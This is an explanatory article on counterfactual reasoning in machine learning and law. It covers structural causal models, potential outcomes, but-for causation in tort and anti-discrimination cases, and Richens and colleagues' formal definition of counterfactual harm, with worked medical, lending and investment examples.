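# Counterfactual definitions of harm, intent and fairness in machine learning

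## What is a counterfactual, and how is one worked out?

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen. Examples are "she would have lived if the doctor had left her alone" and "he would have got the loan if he were white". People use counterfactuals to judge whether a decision harmed someone, whether someone meant to bring about a result, or whether a refusal was discriminatory. Machine learning researchers have turned these judgements into formal definitions because software is now used in decisions about medicine, credit and criminal justice, and a programmer who wants it to avoid harm has to write down what harm is. The definitions differ considerably, but they all compare an outcome that occurred with one that nobody saw, and they draw on shared tools from statistics, computer science and philosophy.

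### Three levels of question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual.

Association concerns which things tend to occur together. With enough records, we can count how many people with headaches felt better an hour after taking an aspirin and compare them with people who didn't take one. But people who take aspirin may have worse headaches, or may also lie down in a dark room, so the comparison mixes the aspirin's effect with the effects of other differences between the groups.

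Intervention concerns the effect of an action, such as whether taking an aspirin will relieve a person's headache. Pearl writes P(relief | aspirin) for the chance of relief among people observed to take the pill, and P(relief | do(aspirin)) for the chance of relief when someone intervenes to give it. A randomised trial measures the second quantity directly, because a coin toss decides who gets the pill and so the two groups are alike on average in every other respect.

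A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. For example, if a woman took an aspirin and her headache went away, would it have gone away without the aspirin? No trial can settle this because, as Pearl and Mackenzie point out in *The Book of Why*, an experimenter cannot withhold a pill from someone who has already swallowed it. A model that can be used to answer counterfactual questions can also be used to answer questions about interventions and associations, but a model that is sufficient for those may not be enough to answer counterfactual questions.

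Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, recount a bet that shows the difference between interventions and counterfactuals. A stranger offers a player $10,000 for correctly calling a coin toss. The player calls heads and loses. On average, calling heads is exactly as good as calling tails, so the average effect of the choice is zero. But this toss landed tails, so calling heads instead of tails cost the player $10,000.

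### Structural causal models

Computing a counterfactual requires a description of how things come about, usually a structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, list its four ingredients: background variables, whose causes lie outside the model; the variables of interest; an equation for each variable of interest, which gives its value from its causes and from background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. Once the background variables have values, the equations determine all the others. All the randomness in the model therefore comes from the background variables, and one setting of them represents one person or one coin toss.

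An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. In the model, this means replacing the variable's equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the effect with the sum and difference of two dice. An observer who sees a sum of 2 knows that both dice show one, so the difference is certainly 0. If somebody intervenes by misreporting the sum as 2, the dice don't change, and the chance of a difference of 0 remains one in six.

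In the medical example, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients all survive if they take a drug, and 70% of them survive without it. Patients without resistance all die if they take the drug, and 30% of them survive without it. Doctors cannot see who is resistant, but they mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients develop in this model.

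In the hospital's records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. Now suppose that an official orders the drug for everyone. A constant replaces the equation for the doctors' choices, and survival is 25%, the share of resistant patients. If the official bans the drug instead, 40% survive. The comparison reverses because the doctors had been giving the drug to the patients it helps.

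### The three steps

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, shows how to compute any counterfactual from a model of this kind. For example, in the equation Y = 2X + U, X could be the hours of tutoring a pupil had, Y her score on a short quiz, and U everything else about her that affects the score. Suppose she had one hour of tutoring and scored 5. What would she have scored with none?

1. *Abduction*: infer the background factors from what happened. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, her U is 3.
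2. *Action*: change the variable. Strike out whatever equation determined her tutoring and write X = 0.
3. *Prediction*: recompute, with the background as inferred. Y = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

Without tutoring she would have scored 3, so the tutoring raised her score by two points. Abduction makes this a statement about her in particular. Suppose that U averages 1 across the school. The forecast score for a randomly chosen pupil without tutoring would then be 1. But this pupil's result already shows that she is stronger than most, and the counterfactual uses that information to calculate her score without tutoring.

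The evidence often narrows the range of possible background factors without fully determining them. Abduction then gives a probability for each possible background, and the prediction is an average over them. In the drug model, for example, suppose a patient went without the drug and died. Before this evidence is taken into account, the chance that the patient is resistant is 25%. But resistant patients rarely go without the drug, and most who go without it survive, so the chance falls to about 2%. The next step is to change the decision to giving the drug. Patients who take the drug survive if and only if they are resistant, so the probability that it would have saved this patient is also about 2%.

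For a patient who went without the drug and lived, the same steps give a probability of resistance of about 11%. The drug would have killed nearly nine in ten of these survivors. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that the doctors in the model chose the right patients to treat, even though giving everybody the drug would be catastrophic.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians often make the same comparisons without writing equations. They start from potential outcomes, the outcomes that one individual would have under each available decision. If the decision is whether to treat a patient, the potential outcomes are Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it. Wang and colleagues trace the idea to Jerzy Neyman, who introduced it for randomised experiments in 1923, and to Donald Rubin, who extended it to other kinds of data in 1974.

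We can observe only one of the two outcomes for each patient. If the patient takes the treatment, we see Y(1) and never Y(0). The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The effect of the treatment on a single patient is Y(1) − Y(0), and one of those terms is always missing. But a randomised trial can estimate the average effect over many patients. The treated group's average outcome estimates the average Y(1) for all patients, the untreated group's estimates the average Y(0), and the estimated effect is the difference between them.

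The notation has two assumptions of its own. The treatment must come in a single version, and one person's treatment must not affect another person's outcome. Vaccines violate the second assumption because a vaccinated person is less likely to pass the disease on to a neighbour. When both assumptions hold, potential outcomes and structural models can be translated into each other, and Y(0) is the outcome the equations give for a person when X is set to 0. For the tutored pupil, Y(1) = 5 and Y(0) = 3.

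### What a perfect trial leaves open

Bareinboim and colleagues give two very small models that no trial can tell apart. In both, the background factor U is a fair coin, tossed once for each patient before treatment begins. In one model the treatment has no effect, so patients with heads recover and patients with tails die with or without it. In the other, the treatment reverses the outcome each patient would have had without it.

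| Patient's coin | Inert: untreated | Inert: treated | Reversing: untreated | Reversing: treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | recovers | recovers | dies | recovers |
| Tails | dies | dies | recovers | dies |

Every column has one recovery and one death. Investigators running a trial of any size would therefore find 50% recovery in each arm under either model, and would correctly conclude that the treatment has no average effect.

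If a patient had the treatment and died, his coin must have been tails. Without the treatment, he would still have died if it is inert, but would have recovered if it reverses fates. So the probability that he would have survived untreated is 0 in one model and 1 in the other, and the investigators could not find out which is right by enrolling more patients.

The models give different values for a cross-world quantity, which is a probability involving two potential outcomes of the same individual. The probability that a patient would die if treated and live if not is 0 when the treatment does nothing and one half when it reverses every patient's outcome. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if they can compute it from the available data and the stated assumptions. This one is not identifiable from the trial. Trial results often confine such a quantity to a narrower range, but for the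 patient who died the range is still 0 to 1.

The same problem arises without a perfectly balanced coin. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every structural causal model, there is another that predicts the same result for every possible experiment but gives a different answer to some counterfactual question. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception.

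The pupil's score was easy to work out because the equation Y = 2X + U assumes that an hour of tutoring adds the same two points for every pupil. Pearl notes that in linear models of this sort, the average effects from a trial are enough to estimate counterfactuals too. A trial could refute the assumption that every pupil gains the same amount but could never confirm it, because both arms could show the same results if some pupils gained more than two points and others less.

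### Closest worlds and forced choices

Philosophers had an account of counterfactuals before there were structural models. In David Lewis's 1973 version, "had A happened, C would have happened" is true, roughly, when C holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A happens. Kit Fine objected that this gives the wrong answer for "had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started", because a world in which somebody had disconnected the switch and nothing much followed is far more like ours than a world in ruins. In a structural model, the intervention changes whether the button is pressed and leaves the wiring alone, so the war follows. Pearl regards this as an advance on Lewis because it relies on mechanisms instead of an elusive notion of similarity, though he adds that his three steps can be read as a version of Lewis's theory in which worlds with the same history count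 as equally similar.

Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, challenge the ladder itself by denying that a counterfactual has to involve an intervention. They describe a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. We can ask whether she would have passed if someone had forced her to attend, or whether she would have passed if someone had observed her attending. The answers can differ, since a student who attends by choice may well have been keener already. Their mathematical framework accommodates both readings. Much of the work on machine decisions uses the first, including Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, whose definition changes what the system did and holds the person's background fixed. That seems the right choice for judging a decision, because the complaint is about what the decision did to this person, not about a different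 person's prospects.

### Utility and but-for causes

Comparing outcomes requires a utility, a number for how good an outcome is for a person or an agent. Richens and colleagues assign utilities to the person affected by the decision, whom they call the user, and allow that the system making the decision may have a different objective. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability under that action. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, giving the drug to every patient in the hospital example has an expected utility of 0.25, and giving it to nobody has 0.40. An official who must choose one rule for everyone and wants the higher average therefore bans the drug. This calculation uses only interventional probabilities, which a good trial can supply.

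A but-for cause is an event without which the outcome would not have occurred. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) state the test as a contrast: treatment rather than no treatment is a but-for cause of death rather than survival if the patient would have survived without the treatment, with the background unchanged. According to Pearl, civil courts hold a defendant responsible if it is more likely than not that the injury would not have occurred but for the defendant's act.

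The probability that the threshold refers to is called the probability of necessity. It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both occurred. In the hospital example, a family might sue because a doctor withheld the drug and the patient died. The probability of necessity is about 2%, so the claim fails. If the family of the treated patient in the coin example sued over his death, the probability would be 0 or 1 depending on which model is true, and the court could not tell which, even with the results of a flawless clinical trial.

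Even with the right model, the but-for test gives odd results when a backup cause was present. If one poisoner kills a man whom a second would otherwise have killed the same evening, the man would have been dead by midnight either way. The test therefore doesn't count the first poisoner's act as a cause of his being dead by midnight, even though the first poisoner plainly killed him. Theories of actual causation try to account for such cases.

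## Why do outcomes alone not show harm, intent or discrimination?

Two treatments can have the same survival rate without being equally harmful, so outcomes alone do not show harm. Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, so half of them still die. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction.

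Both treatments have a survival rate of 80%. Treatment 1 cures 60 of every 100 patients, and half of the remaining 40 recover unaided. To work out who dies, Richens and colleagues write a structural model with three background factors: whether a patient would recover untreated, whether treatment 1 fails to work on them, and whether they are allergic to treatment 2. Because the factors are independent, half of the allergic patients would have recovered without treatment.

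| Of every 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 50 × 0.8 = 40 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 50 × 0.6 = 30 | 50 × 0.8 = 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 50 × 0.4 = 20 | 50 × 0.2 = 10 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 50 × 0.2 = 10 |
| All recoveries | 80 | 80 |

Everyone who dies on treatment 1 would have died anyway, but ten of the twenty who die on treatment 2 would have lived without it. Treatment 2 also saves ten more patients from the disease than treatment 1 does, which offsets those ten deaths and makes the survival rates equal. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it achieves the same recovery rate without killing anyone who would have lived.

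The figure of ten depends on the assumption of independence. If the disease would have killed all the allergic patients anyway, treatment 2 would kill nobody who would otherwise have lived. If all the allergic patients would have recovered without treatment, it would kill 20 people who would otherwise have lived. In every case, survival would be 50% without treatment and 80% with either treatment, so counting survivors could not confirm the assumption.

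The result also depends on comparing each treatment with no treatment. If we compare the treatments with each other instead, they are equally harmful. Of the 20 patients who die on treatment 1, 16 would have lived on treatment 2, because four in five are not allergic to it. Likewise, 16 of the 20 who die on treatment 2 would have lived on treatment 1.

### Two lenders with the same records

A lender's records can be just as uninformative about discrimination. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) study fairness tests that use only three facts about each person: a protected attribute (a characteristic, such as race or sex, that decisions may not lawfully or fairly depend on), the score a model gave them, and what they later did, such as repay a loan. They call these tests "oblivious", and their own proposal, equalized odds, is one of them. It requires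 that the spread of scores among people who repay be the same in every group, and likewise among people who default.

They then construct two lending scenarios that no oblivious test can distinguish. In the first, a profiling lender has each applicant's financial record and also knows something that reveals which of two groups they belong to, such as the language they speak at home. One group repays more often, so the most accurate score is the applicant's record plus one point for members of that group and minus one point for everyone else. In the second, a wealth lender scores applicants only on their wealth. One group is richer on average, but two equally wealthy people are equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to.

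Suppose two applicants from different groups with the same record of 0.5 apply to the profiling lender. Their scores are 1.5 and −0.5, and in the model their chances of repaying are 95% and 27%. At the wealth lender, two people with those scores have wealth of 1.5 and −0.5 and the same chances of repaying. Hardt and colleagues chose the probabilities so that each combination of group, score and repayment is as common at one lender as at the other.

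Any oblivious test must therefore pass both lenders or fail both, and both fail equalized odds. The same correction also applies to both, taking a point from each member of the favoured group and giving a point to each member of the other. This removes the profiling lender's adjustment for group and leaves the financial record. But it introduces an adjustment for group at the wealth lender, which had none before, and Hardt and colleagues call this a form of "corrective discrimination".

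More data would not necessarily help. An auditor with every applicant's group, financial record and wealth could find that wealth always equalled the record plus or minus one point, depending on group, and both causal explanations would still fit the data. But a criterion that refers to causal structure can separate the two cases, as *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) explains. If we change the lender's belief about an applicant's group and leave her record alone, her score moves by two points at the profiling lender and stays the same at the wealth lender. This does not settle whether it is fair to rely on wealth that may itself reflect the group a person was born into.

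This problem is less severe than the one with the treatments. An experimenter could in principle distinguish the lenders' scenarios by giving money to randomly chosen applicants and checking whether they repaid more often. No experiment could reveal which of the patients who died on treatment 2 would have lived without it. In practice, auditors usually have only records. Hardt and colleagues recommend using their test to find concerns that need investigation, and say it cannot prove that a system is fair or unfair.

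### The same act for different reasons

Even a complete account of how an act led to an outcome may not show intent. Suppose two nurses, Anna and Ben, each give a dying patient a dose of a painkiller that relieves pain but shortens life. Anna wants to relieve the pain, while Ben wants the patient dead because he expects to inherit. The drug, the dose and the time of death are the same. But if the drug had relieved pain without shortening life, Anna would still have given it and Ben would have looked for something else.

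The counterfactual here is what the agent would have chosen, whereas for harm it is what would have happened to the patient. Richens and colleagues note that formal definitions of blame, intent and responsibility also use structural causal models.

People can intend things that they don't want for their own sake. *Bostock v. Clayton County* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2020) gives the example of someone who burns down a neighbour's house only to improve the view. This is intentional arson, even though the arsonist would have left the house standing if it had not been in the way.

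Manipulation is also hard to identify from outcomes alone. For example, two travel agents might each tell a customer that only two seats remain at the current price. Both statements are true and both customers buy. One agent said it because it was true and the customer needed to know, while the other says it to every customer and would have said it with 200 seats left. Transcripts of the two sales would look the same. One sale is not enough to show what an agent would have said if more seats had been left, but an investigator could learn a lot about this by watching both agents on days when the plane is nearly empty.

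### The but-for test in court

Courts used counterfactuals long before anyone wrote them into software. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, publishes influential summaries of US law called Restatements. Section 26 of its third Restatement of Torts, reproduced by Open Casebook, adopts the but-for test. Robertson (2009), in *Three Arguable Mistakes*, reports the explanation that the test dominates because it matches our intuitive concept of causation.

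When lawyers consider what would have happened otherwise, they change only the unreasonable part of the defendant's conduct, according to CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of a torts casebook. If a driver was doing 50 in a 30 zone, they ask whether the crash would have happened at 30, not whether it would have happened if he had stayed at home.

US courts also apply the but-for test to discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to dismiss or otherwise discriminate against an individual "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Clayton County, in Georgia, dismissed Gerald Bostock, a child welfare worker, soon after he joined a gay softball league. The Supreme Court had to decide whether dismissing someone for being gay counts as dismissing them because of sex. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, said that judges applying the test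 should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". He imagined two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men and are otherwise identical in the employer's eyes. If the employer dismisses the man for this attraction but keeps the woman, the man would have kept his job had he been a woman, so his sex is a but-for cause of the dismissal. The dismissal can have other but-for causes too, just as a collision can have two if one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal.

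An employer can discriminate even if it dismisses equal numbers of men and women. Gorsuch described an employer who dismisses Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine, and concluded that both dismissals are illegal. A policy can also discriminate when it is based on accurate statistics. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. In 1978 the Court ruled against the department because an individual woman would have paid less if she had been a man, and she might well die as early as a man. The department used sex much as the profiling lender uses group membership.

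An employer cannot avoid liability for discrimination by not learning an applicant's protected attribute. The employers in *Bostock* imagined an application form with a box for gay or transgender applicants to tick, where someone else removes any information about the applicant's sex. Gorsuch compared this to a form with a single box for anyone who is "either black or Catholic". An employer who rejects everyone who ticks that box discriminates by race and religion without knowing any applicant's race or religion.

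When we change one thing in a counterfactual, we still have to decide what stays the same. If we change Bostock's sex but keep his attraction to men, he becomes a straight woman and keeps his job. If we change his sex but keep him gay, he becomes a woman attracted to women and loses it. Krishnamurthi and Salib explain in *Bostock and Conceptual Causation* that the majority treated being a man and being attracted to men as the relevant characteristics, while Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, treated sexual orientation as a separate characteristic that Title VII does not cover. The majority replied that an employer who dismisses both gay men and lesbians penalises each of them for an attraction it would accept in someone of the other sex.

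A similar disagreement arose in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025). A Tennessee law bars doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria, but lets them prescribe the same drugs for certain other conditions. The dissenting justices imagined a girl who takes the drugs to suppress facial hair inconsistent with her sex, and argued that a boy could not get them for the same purpose. The majority answered that changing the girl's sex does not determine the boy's diagnosis, and that he could get the drugs if he had precocious puberty but not if he had gender dysphoria. The majority concluded that sex was not a but-for cause under the reasoning in *Bostock*, and did not decide whether that reasoning applies outside Title VII.

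### Where the law departs from it

The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose two careless campers start separate fires that reach a cabin at the same moment, and either fire would have destroyed it. Like the first poisoner, neither camper is a but-for cause, because the harm would have happened anyway. Section 27 of the Restatement treats both campers as causes, because each would have been a but-for cause if the other had not acted. This test is still counterfactual, but it compares what would happen with and without each camper's fire in the absence of the other fire.

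Lawyers disagree about whether the camper should escape liability if the other fire came from lightning. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) describes a debate on this within the American Law Institute. Those who favoured letting the camper escape liability thought it unfair to make people pay for harm that would have occurred without any wrongdoing. Sebok's *Damages* summarises the Institute's text on remedies, in which the Institute takes no position on simultaneous fires of this kind. But if the camper's fire comes first and lightning would have destroyed the cabin later, the camper is not liable under that text for damage that would have occurred anyway.

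The earlier Restatements of 1939 and 1965 also offered a looser test, under which conduct could count as a cause if it was a substantial factor in the harm. According to Garmisa (2021), the third Restatement dropped this test, and the highest court in Massachusetts agreed with its reasons and adopted the but-for test in most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

Since Congress changed employment law in 1991, a worker can win a Title VII claim by showing that sex was a "motivating factor" in a decision, even if it was not a but-for cause. For example, suppose a manager dismisses a woman partly for theft and partly because she is a woman, but would have dismissed a man for the theft alone. Her sex still played a part in the manager's reasoning, and that can be enough for liability. However, according to the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*, the Supreme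 Court held in March 2020 that people who sue for race discrimination under section 1981, a provision dating from 1866, must show that race was a but-for cause.

### Must the software make the comparison?

Even if harm is comparative, a system that chooses treatments may not have to calculate which patients would have lived without treatment. A hospital could program its software to choose treatment 1 over treatment 2 whenever both are available. This would spare the ten patients, and only the people who wrote the rule would have to consider counterfactuals.

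Richens and colleagues argue that objectives defined only on actions and outcomes can become harmful when circumstances change, while others hold that a decision-maker needs only average outcomes. The hospital's rule could go out of date if, for example, the hospital acquired a reliable test for the allergy. It could then give treatment 2 to the 80 patients in every 100 who are not allergic, all of whom would recover, and treatment 1 to the other 20, of whom 16 would recover. That makes 96 survivors, compared with 80 under the old rule. But software that only maximised survival could find this policy from the average results of a trial that recorded who was allergic. It would not need to estimate which patients would have lived untreated, and in this model it would not kill any of them.

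## How is harm defined by what would have happened otherwise?

The most widely held definition of harm among philosophers is the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off without it. "Better off" means better off on balance. If a rescuer saves your life but breaks your leg, the rescue benefits you overall, even though the broken leg by itself is a harm. In *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, Carlson (2018) grants that the account is simple and fits our intuitions, but argues against it.

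The account also measures how harmful an event is. *Explaining Harm* (Pitcovski, 2022) examines a version in which an event is harmful to the extent that the person would have been better off without it. An accident that deprives someone of thirty good years is therefore worse for her than one that deprives her of a week.

Much of the counterfactual account's appeal comes from cases where the victim never feels anything bad. Someone killed painlessly in her sleep doesn't suffer, but she loses the life she would have had. Under the main rival, the causal account, an event harms someone by causing her to be in a bad state. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, point out that the causal account has trouble explaining what is wrong with a painless killing if a bad state is one that is bad in itself, such as pain.

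If a bad state is instead one that is worse than the person's earlier state, the causal account misses the harm in another case. A boy is recovering from a long illness when his mother secretly gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He ends up no worse than he was before the drug, but under the counterfactual account he is harmed because he would have recovered fully without it. Similarly, a thief who takes half of a lottery winner's prize harms her even though she is still rich.

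Johansson and Risberg reject both accounts, partly because of cases with backup causes, like the two poisoners. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, answers such objections by arguing that the right comparison depends on context. *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* raises the more general objection that in most ordinary cases it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off. A formal definition can partly accommodate this by giving each possible alternative outcome a probability.

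### The formula

Richens and colleagues make two changes to the philosophers' account. They replace "if the action had not been performed" with a named baseline action, because not giving a patient a drug could mean giving her nothing, a placebo or another drug. And where they cannot tell what would have happened under the baseline, they average over the possibilities. The harm done by an action, once we know how it turned out, is

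h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(a₀) = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(a₀, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the baseline could have produced. The symbols mean:

- a is the action taken, such as giving treatment 2, and a₀ is the baseline action, such as giving no treatment.
- x is the context, meaning facts that the action cannot influence, such as the patient's medical history.
- y is the outcome that occurred.
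- Y(a₀) is the potential outcome under the baseline, and P(Y(a₀) = y* | a, x, y) is the probability that it would have been y*, given everything that did happen. Abduction, action and prediction on a structural causal model supply this probability.
- U is the person's utility, which can depend on the action and the context as well as the outcome.
- max{0, …} keeps the difference in utility if the baseline would have been better and replaces it with zero otherwise.

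Treatment 2 can cause a fatal allergic reaction, and half of the patients who die on it would have lived without it. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, a patient who dies after this treatment has a 0.5 probability of having lost one unit of utility and a 0.5 probability of having lost nothing. The harm to her is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The harm to a patient who recovers is zero, because no baseline outcome could have been better.

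A doctor choosing a treatment does not know what its outcome will be, so she needs the expected harm, which averages h over the treatment's possible outcomes. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and each death has a harm of 0.5, so its expected harm is 0.1, or ten lives per hundred patients. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero.

Without max{0, …}, the patients whom a treatment saves would cancel out the patients it kills. Treatment 2 saves 40 patients in every 100 and kills 10 who would have lived. If we subtracted its outcomes from the baseline's, we would get a harm of −0.3, a net gain of 30 lives per 100 that hides the 10 deaths. Keeping only the positive part of each difference prevents a benefit to one patient from offsetting a loss to another. Richens and colleagues define benefit in the same way with the subtraction reversed, so it counts only the cases where the person did better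 than under the baseline.

### Why maximising expected utility ignores harm

Benefit minus harm equals the amount by which a patient's utility under the chosen action exceeds her utility under the baseline. Call this difference d. If d is positive, her benefit is d and her harm is zero. If d is negative, her benefit is zero and her harm is −d.

Now average over all patients. The average of d is the average utility under the action minus the average utility under the baseline, so

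expected utility of the action − expected utility of the baseline = expected benefit − expected harm.

For treatment 1 the right-hand side is 0.3 − 0, and for treatment 2 it is 0.4 − 0.1. Both equal 0.3, which is the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. The left-hand side contains only averages that a trial can measure. Each term on the right depends on how individual patients' outcomes under one action relate to their outcomes under the other, but that dependence cancels when we subtract the second term from the first.

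A system that maximises expected utility ranks actions only by their expected benefit minus their expected harm. If one action has 0.1 more of each than another, their expected utilities are equal and the system has no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues call such a system indifferent to harm. Every unit of harm still counts against an action, but the system will accept any amount of harm that brings a slightly larger amount of benefit.

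### Putting a price on harm

To make a system averse to harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from the person's utility. The harm-penalised utility is

V = U − λh

where λ (lambda) is a weight that the designer chooses. Expected utility has already counted each unit of harm once, so the penalty raises its total cost to 1 + λ. With a weight of 1, the system accepts a unit of harm only if it brings at least two units of benefit. With a weight of zero it maximises ordinary expected utility, and with a negative weight it would seek out harm.

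The table gives the expected score of each option in the treatment example.

| Weight λ | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

With any positive weight, the system chooses treatment 1. But if the hospital has only treatment 2 and the weight is above 3, the system leaves everyone untreated, and 50 of every 100 patients survive instead of 80. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) warns that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under the policy this approach selects than under a policy chosen by average outcomes.

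A designer can also cap harm instead of assigning it a penalty, as in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024). The system in that paper gives a human expert a set of possible answers, and harm occurs when the expert would have answered correctly alone but answers incorrectly with the system's help. The user chooses the largest average harm they will tolerate, and the method searches for settings that keep average harm below that limit.

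Harm can also be measured by the number of people harmed or by the size of their losses. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns software that learns a policy for a series of decisions, measures both. Its harm rate is the share of people who do worse under the action that is better on average, and its harm value is the average loss. The two are equal when every outcome is life or death. When outcomes are amounts of money, a small loss for many people and a ruinous loss for one can have the same harm value but very different harm rates.

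### An assistant that manages an investment

Richens and colleagues use an investment to show how aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. Alice puts $80 into the stock market. Her return follows a bell curve with an average of $100 and a standard deviation of $100, so it has about a 16% chance of being negative. An AI assistant can take one of three actions: multiply the investment, and therefore the gain or loss, by any number K from 0 to 20; make a trade that adds exactly $10 to whatever she would have got; or cancel the investment and return her $80. The baseline is to leave the investment alone.

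An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. Alice's expected return is then $2,000, but if she would have lost $100 without the assistant, she now loses $2,000.

A standard remedy in finance is to subtract a penalty for variance, which measures how widely the return is spread around its average. The assistant then scores each action by its expected return minus the variance times a weight for risk. Alice's original investment has a variance of 100², or 10,000, and multiplying the investment by K multiplies the variance by K². The table compares the options at three weights.

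| Risk weight | Best multiple, and its score | Add $10 | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | K = 2.5, scoring 125 | 90 | 80 |
| 0.003 | K = 1.67, scoring 83 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.004 | K = 1.25, scoring 63 | 70 | 80 |

The assistant enlarges the investment when the weight is low and cancels it when the weight is above about 0.0031. No weight makes it take the extra $10. Taking the $10 doesn't change the variance, so the assistant would prefer it to doing nothing, but one of the other options always scores higher. Cancelling scores well because it removes the market's ups and downs, which Alice had accepted when she invested. But there is a 58% chance that her investment would have returned more than $80, and in those cases cancelling it has cost her money.

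The harm-averse assistant never cancels Alice's investment, because cancelling lowers her expected return and often leaves her worse off than the baseline. Adding $10 always leaves her better off, so its harm is zero. Multiplying the investment by K harms her only when the return is negative. Each increase of one in K adds about $108 of expected benefit and $8.33 of expected harm, a ratio of 13 to 1. The assistant therefore multiplies the investment by 20 if the weight on harm is below about 11.9 and adds the $10 if the weight is higher, so it never lowers her expected return.

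This separates losses the assistant causes from losses the market would have caused anyway, but it does not make the assistant cautious. Even with a weight of 10, Alice has a 16% chance of losing money, and her average loss in those cases is about $1,050 on an $80 investment. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent averse to harm can still handle risk badly. A client who cares about both harm and risk would need a penalty for each.

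### A lower dose of an antipsychotic

Richens and colleagues also apply the method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with less dramatic results. They use a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to the combined results of randomised trials. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose, and how much that improvement varies. Utility is the improvement in symptoms, and the baseline is a dose of zero.

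The dose with the greatest average improvement is 19.3 mg a day. With a weight of 100 on harm, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Near 19.3 mg, the average improvement hardly changes with the dose, while the expected harm rises steeply. Reducing the dose a little can therefore halve the expected harm while lowering the average improvement by 0.2%. Reducing it further, to somewhat below 17.3 mg, removes 90% of the harm and lowers the average improvement by 2%.

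These percentages describe a very small amount of harm. With the published parameters, the formula gives an average improvement of about 10.4 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Roughly four patients in a thousand do worse than they would have without the drug. That is why the weight has to be so large before the recommended dose moves by 2 mg.

All of these figures come from the fitted model, and nobody tested the lower dose on patients to count how many avoided harm. The figures also depend on assumptions about how each patient would have done without the drug. For example, the model includes random variation in symptoms unrelated to the dose. It treats this variation as identical for each patient with or without the drug, so the variation cancels out when harm is calculated. The illustration shows what the method would recommend if the model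 were right, but it isn't evidence that 17.3 mg is safer in practice.

### Objectives computed from outcomes

Alice could get the behaviour she wants without counterfactuals by telling her assistant to favour the clever trade. A hospital could likewise program its software to count a death on treatment 2 as worse than a death on treatment 1. Richens and colleagues argue that no fix of this kind works in every environment.

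A factual objective scores a decision by the action, the context and the outcome, and the aim is to maximise the average score. Examples include survival, profit, the total reward used in reinforcement learning, and a score that software has learned from people's ratings of its behaviour. An action is "strictly harmful" if some other action has at least as high an expected utility for the person and a lower expected harm, so the harm is needless. An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if maximising it can lead to such an action.

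A system that maximises harm-penalised utility never chooses an action if another is at least as useful and less harmful, because the other action would have a higher penalised score. This holds in every environment, for any positive weight on harm.

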